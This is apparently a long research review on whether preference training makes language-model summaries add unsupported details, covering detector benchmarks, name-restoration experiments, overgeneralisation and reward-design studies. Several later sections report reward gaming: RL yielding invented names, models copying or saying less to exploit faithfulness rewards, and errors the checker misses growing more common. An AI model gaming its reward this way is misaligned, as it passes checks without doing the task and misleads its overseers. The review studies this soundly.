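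For nine of 13 detectors, over 70% of the mistakes were harmful hallucinations that the detector passed as faithful. The August table also suggests that HHEM flags few clean summaries by mistake, since otherwise no model could have scored 0.7%. The published rates are therefore probably too low, at least for short articles. If HHEM catches only one hallucinated summary in four and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 2.8% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 6% for GPT-4o. Nobody knows the right correction for documents of 32,000 tokens, since most *FaithBench* passages have fewer than 400 words.

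People also found the task difficult. In the first round, the annotators worked independently, and in some batches their agreement was no better than chance. It rose substantially after they discussed their disagreements.

### Additions that readers welcome

Bao and colleagues separated harmful hallucinations from benign ones. A benign hallucination isn't supported by the source, but it is true or sensible enough that a reader would accept or even welcome it. They labeled cases "questionable" when reasonable people might differ, and gave each summary the worst label that applied to any part of it.

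| Model | Harmful | Questionable at worst | Benign at worst | Any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.0% | 9.3% | 8.0% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.0% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.0% | 13.3% | 21.3% | 82.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 69.3% | 8.0% | 6.7% | 84.0% |

The rates are high because the cases are hard, and shouldn't be read as typical. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ties for third of ten models if only harmful hallucinations count, but falls to seventh if every unsupported addition counts, including benign ones, as it does under the strict view of faithfulness used here.

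This is close to the hypothesis that a capable model adds material that readers like but the source lacks. But with 75 summaries per model, 21.3% is only 16 summaries, and the benign label also covers conclusions a model reached by reasoning. The study also can't show whether Claude learned to add such material from human preferences, because a model that knows more can add more true background whatever its training rewarded.

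### Putting the right name back

Models can also replace what a source says with facts learned in training. *Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) planted false names in 1,000 passages from Wikipedia and checked whether models restored the true ones. In the paper's example, a teacher asks a model to summarize a student's essay that calls Confucius a US philosopher of the Civil War period. The summary instead calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period.

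They replaced names in two ways. They either added random noise to a name's numerical representation and took the word nearest the result, which might turn "Einstein" into "Bohr", or asked a model such as GPT-4o for a plausible substitute of the same type. The summarizing models then received the altered passage with only the instruction "Summarize the given text." An altered name counted as restored if the true name appeared in the summary and the false one didn't.

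Larger models restored more names. With the first kind of replacement, GPT-4.1 restored about 6% and GPT-4o 5.35%, while GPT-4o-mini's rate was roughly half of GPT-4o's. Llama 3.1 8B restored about twice as many as Llama 3.2 1B. Li and colleagues suggest that bigger models make more corrections because they know more. On the leaderboard, by contrast, the smallest models did worst. Larger models seem to make fewer comprehension errors but more "corrections", and ordinary news articles contain few planted mistakes to correct.

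These are percentages of all altered names, including those a summary left out, so the share restored among names that a summary did mention must be higher. Omission may also explain much of the effect of position. GPT-4o restored 11.81% of altered names in the first quarter of a passage and 0.97% in the last quarter, but Wikipedia puts the most important facts first, so a summary is more likely to mention them.

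Some restorations could be reasonable interpretations of the altered text. Replacing one name in a Wikipedia passage can leave many clues to the original, and the random method sometimes produces a word that looks like a mistake. Llama 2-Chat similarly restored the first names of famous politicians in Steen and Markert's altered news articles.

When Li and colleagues added an instruction to use only the given text and not the models' "interior knowledge", the rate for GPT-4.1 fell from over 5% to below 2.5%, and GPT-4o's fell by about half. The models could evidently follow the source more closely than they did by default.

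A restored name is an addition because it appears in the summary but nowhere in the source. Li and colleagues class it as an intrinsic hallucination, since it also contradicts the source. It looks helpful because it is true. A rater would approve of it after checking an encyclopedia, and even without checking would find the sentence about Confucius sensible. But the teacher wanted to know what the student had written, and the summary removes the student's mistake, which was the most important thing to report. The same applies to a lawyer summarising a witness statement that contains a wrong date.

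This is a smaller version of what Zahraei and colleagues found with whole claims. It is equally weak evidence about added detail, because the number of named entities stays the same. Li and colleagues did not test any model before its preference training, so the cause could just as well be a tendency to favor familiar associations.

### Claims that outgrow their evidence

A summary can be unfaithful without adding specifics if it states a conclusion more broadly than its source does. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) looked for such conclusions by comparing 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. For instance, if a paper reports that a drug reduced pain in the patients studied, a summary that says the drug reduces pain has dropped the limits on the finding.

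Most models overgeneralised even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26% to 73% of cases. In a direct comparison, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

This habit might even lower a count of unsupported names, because a model often generalises by leaving out the number of patients, the place or the dates. The embellished pool summary had the opposite problem of adding details. Preference training could still be involved. Hosking and colleagues found that raters scored assertive answers higher and noticed fewer of the mistakes in them, and "reduces pain" is more assertive than "reduced pain in 84 adults". But science journalism overgeneralises too, and a model could have picked up the habit in pretraining.

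### What finished models can settle

Comparing the averages of models with and without preference training in the August table would be unreliable, because even two models built on closely related bases give contradictory results.

| Base family | No described preference training | With preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | Orca 2: 2.5%, 66 words | Llama 2-Chat: 10.5%, 82 words |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3: 9.5%, 98 words | Neural-Chat v3-3: 2.6%, 61 words |

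The first pair seems to strongly support the hypothesis. Microsoft made Orca 2 by fine-tuning Llama 2 without RLHF or DPO, and it hallucinated a quarter as often as Meta's own chat version. The second pair is equally strong evidence against the hypothesis, since Intel used DPO for Neural-Chat, which hallucinated less than the model it was paired with. In both pairs, the model that did better also wrote shorter summaries, and the two models were fine-tuned on completely different data. Preference training also influenced Orca 2 indirectly, because it learned from answers by OpenAI's preference-trained models.

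The problem is worse for the newest commercial models because their developers disclose so little about training. One stage of training might weaken a model's grounding in its sources, and another might restore it by penalizing unsupported claims. The finished model would have a low rate of unsupported claims, and nobody outside the company could tell that the first stage had done harm.

These low rates rule out the strongest version of the hypothesis, that preference training inevitably produces a model that regularly adds invented details to its summaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o are both preference-trained, yet they rarely add anything unsupported when given a clear instruction and a short article, even after a generous allowance for errors the judge misses. People who just paste in an article and ask for a summary may get worse results, given how much one sentence of instruction helped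 in Li and colleagues' experiment.

The rates also limit how much harm preference training could have done. If 6% of GPT-4o's summaries of short articles contain a hallucination, preference training can be responsible for hallucinations in at most 6% of those summaries. It could still have doubled or tripled the rate, as it more than doubled InstructGPT's. For long and technical documents, the limit is above 10% for several leading models.

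## Experiments that change the reward

Changing the reward, training again, and seeing whether the summaries change is a more direct test than studying finished models, where the effects of preference training can't be separated from those of everything else the developer did. Several teams have run this experiment with rewards for staying close to the source, and the choice of reward matters a great deal. But improving grounding with a new reward doesn't prove that human preferences had damaged it. In two of the clearest cases below, SFT examples that went beyond the source seem to have taught the model to add unsupported details.

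### Four names, all from the source

*Controlling Conditional Language Models without Catastrophic Forgetting* (Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues, 2021) first reported an experiment on named entities that Korbak also describes in *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024). A summary met the target if it had at least four named entities and all of them appeared in the source. Software checked the entities, so the experiment used no human preferences. It used T5-small, a very small Google model, with 5,000 CNN/Daily Mail articles for training and another 5,000 for testing.

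Plain reinforcement learning gives a summary a reward of 1 if it meets the target and 0 if it doesn't. A clumsy list of four names from the article gets the same reward as a good summary, and nothing keeps the model close to its original writing style.

The alternative, distribution matching, starts by defining the ideal model:

$$p(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, b(x,y)$$

Here $b$ is 1 if the summary meets the target and 0 otherwise. The ideal model is therefore the original model with every failing summary removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up in proportion. During training, a successful summary gets less weight if the new model already writes it more often than the ideal model would, which prevents the new model from relying on a single way to meet the target.

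Plain reinforcement learning made the model name a large number of entities, many of them irrelevant or invented. Source precision didn't rise, and overlap with the human-written summaries fell. Distribution matching raised the number of entities, source precision and the overlap. Korbak's explanation is that the original model had named too few of the article's entities. (The thesis's formula for source precision divides by the number of entities in the source, which would make it recall, but the description and the results fit precision.)

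Plain reinforcement learning produced invented names, which is odd because a single one reduces the reward to zero. Naming more entities is probably easier to learn than naming only supported ones, and a model that names many will sometimes meet the target by luck.

A third method, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty as in RLHF, barely changed the model. In theory it could have done as well as distribution matching. Its exact solution multiplies the odds of meeting the target by $e^{1/\beta}$, so it approaches the ideal model above as $\beta$ shrinks. If 1% of the original summaries met the target, the exact solution would raise that to only 2.7% at $\beta = 1$, but to 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$. The same reward can therefore produce invented names, better summaries or almost no change, depending on the training method and its settings.

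### Entailment as a reward

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) rewarded support for the whole summary rather than for its names. The reward was the log-probability, according to an entailment classifier, that the article entailed the summary, meaning that the summary followed from the article. A KL penalty kept the model near its SFT version.

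The experiments used T5 models with up to 11 billion parameters, fine-tuned on XSum, a BBC dataset whose reference summaries often contain details missing from the article. For 100 test articles, three raters judged each summary and had to answer "no" if they found even a slight flaw.

| Summaries | Classifier finds them entailed | Raters find them fully supported | Raters find them salient | Average length in tokens |
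|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| SFT without the unsupported examples | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
| Entailment reward, stronger penalty | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |
| Entailment reward, weaker penalty | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |
| The BBC's own | – | 23.6% | 62.6% | – |

The reward doubled the share of summaries that raters found fully supported. Using the same classifier to remove unsupported examples before SFT helped much less, even though this cut the training set by 40%.

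Shorter summaries explain only part of the gain. If every token were equally likely to introduce an error, cutting the average length from 21.7 to 17.7 tokens would raise the supported share from 27.3% to about 35%. But the summaries also lost detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier's verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail such as a time, a place or the reason for an arrest, and in 13 it had replaced a specific detail with a broader description. One summary had said that two astronauts landed in Florida, and the later version said that they returned to Earth.

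Raters didn't seem to mind losing these details, since they rated the summaries as more salient than before. But XSum summaries are a single sentence, and a reader of a longer summary may well want to know where the astronauts landed.

### Preference pairs from a hallucination detector

In the next study, SFT made the problem worse and preference training reduced it. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B Instruct turn doctors' notes about a hospital stay into a summary for the patient.

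To build preference pairs, the model wrote a summary, and a detector marked the parts that the notes didn't support. The model then revised those parts, and the marking and revising repeated until the detector found nothing or the process reached a limit. DPO then trained the model to prefer the revised summary to the first draft. The best results came with MedCAT, a program that links medical terms in the notes and the summary to standard vocabularies. Two clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each summary, independently marked the errors and then settled their disagreements.

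| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | All hallucinations | Unsupported additions | Contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 29 | 21 | 8 |
| SFT on clinicians' summaries | 57 | 50 | 7 |
| Revision without a detector | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Revision with MedCAT | 25 | 24 | 1 |
| DPO on pairs made with MedCAT | 15 | 7 | 8 |

SFT nearly doubled the number of hallucinations. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. This is probably because hospital staff draw on more than these notes when they write to patients, so their summaries contain facts that aren't in the notes. Earlier models learned to add detail in the same way when they were trained on the opening sentences of BBC articles.

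DPO produced two-thirds fewer additions than prompting alone, but no fewer contradictions. This is puzzling because revision with the same detector had cut contradictions to one. With such small counts, the difference may be due to chance.

The detector seems to matter, since revision without one didn't reduce hallucinations. But Seethakantha and colleagues didn't run DPO on pairs made without a detector, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement after training depended on the detector.

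They also don't report the number of test summaries, their length or how much of the notes they covered, so the DPO model may have made fewer errors partly by writing less. The clinicians' average relevance score rose from 3.23 to 3.90, which makes a large loss of content unlikely. The revision instructions also required the model to add important facts that the draft had left out. In smaller tests with one clinician, hallucinations fell from 26 to 13 for Llama 3.2 3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma 3 4B.

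### The same algorithm with different preferences

DPO can improve or harm grounding, depending on which answers are labeled as preferred. Training on rebuilt preference pairs halved the gap that Zahraei and colleagues measured, and training on pairs chosen for accuracy made the biographies in *FLAME* more factual.

Choi, Chae and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based Preference Optimization in Abstractive Summarization without Human Feedback*, compared training on human and automatic preferences for summaries of Reddit posts. AlignScore, an automatic measure of faithfulness, was 89.2 for GPT-J after SFT. It fell to 83.1 after RLHF on the human choices that Stiennon and colleagues had collected, and to 88.1 after DPO on the same choices. It rose to 91.6 after DPO on automatic pairs, in which the preferred summary came from a search for the most probable text and the rejected one from very random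 sampling.

The fall after RLHF seems to contradict Stiennon and colleagues, whose raters found summaries more accurate after RLHF. However, the models differ, and part of the fall may come from more paraphrasing, as in Wu and colleagues' experiment. Roit and colleagues also ran their entailment classifier on the original RLHF summaries. It accepted 94.6% of them, compared with 94.1% of the summaries from their own SFT model, although the RLHF summaries were a third longer. Training on human preferences had evidently made those summaries longer without making them noticeably less faithful.

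Rewards for checkable answers can weaken grounding too. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) trained small reasoning models to answer questions about supplied texts. Rewarding only the final answer made their reasoning less faithful to the text, even when the answer was correct. Adding a reward for faithful steps reduced the problem.

### Reward models that score unfamiliar claims low

A reward model can also encourage invention when it lacks the knowledge to score an answer accurately. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found that in such cases the model defaults to the typical score of the unfamiliar answers in its training data. If those answers mostly scored high, it will overrate invented facts.

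They tested this on biographies and on plots of books and films, which Llama 2 7B wrote from memory. Every true fact earned 2 points and every false one lost 3, so a fact was worth including only if the chance that it was true, $p$, satisfied

$$2p - 3(1-p) > 0, \quad \text{that is, } p > 0.6$$

Checking every answer against Wikipedia during training would have been too slow, so they trained two reward models to predict the points. One learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which can correctly state many facts that Llama can't. The other, which they call conservative, learned from Llama's own answers. Llama is usually wrong when it writes about something obscure, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

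| Share of facts that were true | SFT | Ordinary reward model | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

In Kang and colleagues' 2024 preprint, training with the conservative reward model led to fewer false facts than training with the ordinary one, and about the same number of true facts.

But answers about obscure subjects became less informative. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model named a town and two actresses. The model trained with the conservative reward answered only that the film is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

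Meta started its reward models from chat-model checkpoints for a similar reason. In summarisation, the reward model can check the article instead of relying on its own knowledge. A conservative reward model would give a low score to any name it couldn't find in the article, including correct abbreviations such as "NRA" for the National Rail Authority.

### A reward for usefulness alone

In *MaxIM*, Jeong, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to keep a running summary of a scientific paper or a conversation within a fixed length. Another model then had to work mainly from the summary. One part of the reward measured how well the summary predicted what that model would need, such as the answers to questions about the paper. A second part rewarded grounding by measuring how much the previous summary and the new text raised the probability of the updated summary's wording.

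The second comparison scores the summary's own words, so an invented sentence gets little or no credit. A reward that instead measured how well the source can be reconstructed from the summary might not penalize an invented sentence added to several true ones.

| | Conversations, contradicted claims | Conversations, supported claims per summary | Papers, contradicted claims | Papers, supported claims per summary |
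|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the grounding reward | 4.3% | 40.3 | 1.1% | 54.0 |
| Without it | 6.5% | 22.0 | 0.6% | 49.9 |

On 500 test conversations, removing the grounding reward increased contradictions by half. (GPT-4.1 was the judge, and it counted fabricated claims as contradictions.) On 338 papers, contradictions were rare either way and slightly rarer without the grounding reward. The results probably differ because the conversation summaries describe the user's goals and feelings, which the model often has to infer, while a paper states most of its content outright.

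The grounded summaries contained more supported claims in both tasks, so grounding didn't require shorter or emptier summaries here. But they seemed slightly less useful at first. Five turns into a conversation, GPT-4.1 preferred the summaries of a model trained only on the final task to those of the untrained model 82.1% of the time for usefulness and 70.5% for truthfulness. For the model trained with the full reward, the figures were 79.5% and 78.6%. Jeong and colleagues attribute the first model's slight lead in usefulness to speculative inferences. This resembles the preference that raters would have under the hypothesis, though the judge was a model and the speculation was about a user's state of mind rather than names. From the eighth turn on, the model trained with the full reward did better on both measures.

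### Fewer names and more copying

A model rewarded for source support can score well by saying very little. A summary that names one person from the article has a source precision of 100%, and so does a copy of the article's first sentence.

Models can respond to these rewards by writing less or by copying. The smallest model that Roit and colleagues trained with the entailment reward, which had 220 million parameters, came to write summaries half as long as the references. Another of Korbak's experiments rewarded error-free computer code and set no minimum length, and plain reinforcement learning produced shorter programs. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) finds that models exploit rewards for faithfulness by copying, and that common defences only move the problem elsewhere.

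False alarms make the loss of detail worse. Suppose the reward in the toy model gives nothing for naming an entity and deducts 0.5 whenever a checker flags one. If the checker wrongly flags 5% of supported entities, training at $\beta = 0.1$ reduces the average number of supported entities from 4 to about 3.1. If it wrongly flags 20%, the average falls to about 1.5. The model would be leaving out correct names because mentioning them risks a penalty.

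The Entity Hallucination Index is supposed to prevent this, since its formula also penalizes leaving out important entities. *Reducing Hallucinations in Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Entity Hallucination Index* used it as the reward for training Flan-T5-Large on meeting transcripts, with plain reinforcement learning and no KL penalty. In one example, the summary before training mentioned a new deal between IBM and Oracle, but IBM didn't appear in the transcript. After training, the summary mentioned an existing agreement with Oracle and Microsoft.

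The index mostly ranged from 0 to 0.55 before training and from 0.3 to 0.6 afterwards. Agreement with the entities in the human-written minutes also improved, from mostly below 0.5 to often between 0.6 and 1. The paper does not give averages, the number of test summaries or source precision, and it reports that the model sometimes copied exact names instead of paraphrasing.

The scores are doubtful, so they are weak evidence that the reward works. If each factor in the formula lies between 0 and 1, the index can't fall below about 0.20, yet the paper reports scores of zero and a score of 0.12 for the IBM summary. It also reports an inverse correlation between the index and entity agreement after training, then describes the two as rising together.

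Stronger experiments show that a model doesn't have to become terse or copy heavily. After training with the weaker penalty, 75% of the words in summaries from Roit and colleagues' largest model also appeared in the article, up from 69%, and the copied stretches were only slightly longer. Korbak's minimum of four entities rules out the emptiest summaries, but plain reinforcement learning met the minimum with irrelevant names. A minimum therefore seems to need a second method that keeps the summary readable, such as distribution matching or a well-chosen KL penalty.

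### Errors that the checker misses

Training can't remove errors that the reward doesn't detect. Roit and colleagues looked at the 39 summaries from their best model that most raters found unsupported. In 28 of them, the error was a local addition, mostly a name, number, place or role that the article didn't contain. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job.

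The classifier had accepted most of these additions. Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on facts learned in training instead of checking the article, much as GPT-4.1 and other summarisers restore the true name when someone has deliberately changed it in the source.

Training still made the summaries more faithful. The share that raters found fully supported rose from 27% to 57%, almost as much as the share the classifier accepted, which rose from 64% to 95%. If the model had mainly learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, the raters' figure would have risen much less. But because the classifier now accepted 95% of summaries, further training on the same reward could do little about the remaining errors.

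The hypothesis is about errors of this kind. If a developer combined this classifier with a reward for detail, training would reduce the additions that the classifier catches and increase the ones it misses. At the toy model's settings, an addition that always goes unnoticed becomes 2.7 times as common. Looking up each name in the article would catch many of the additions that the classifier misses, but it would accept a name from the article in the wrong role. The evaluation therefore needs a different check from the one used in the reward, preferably by people with the article in front of them.
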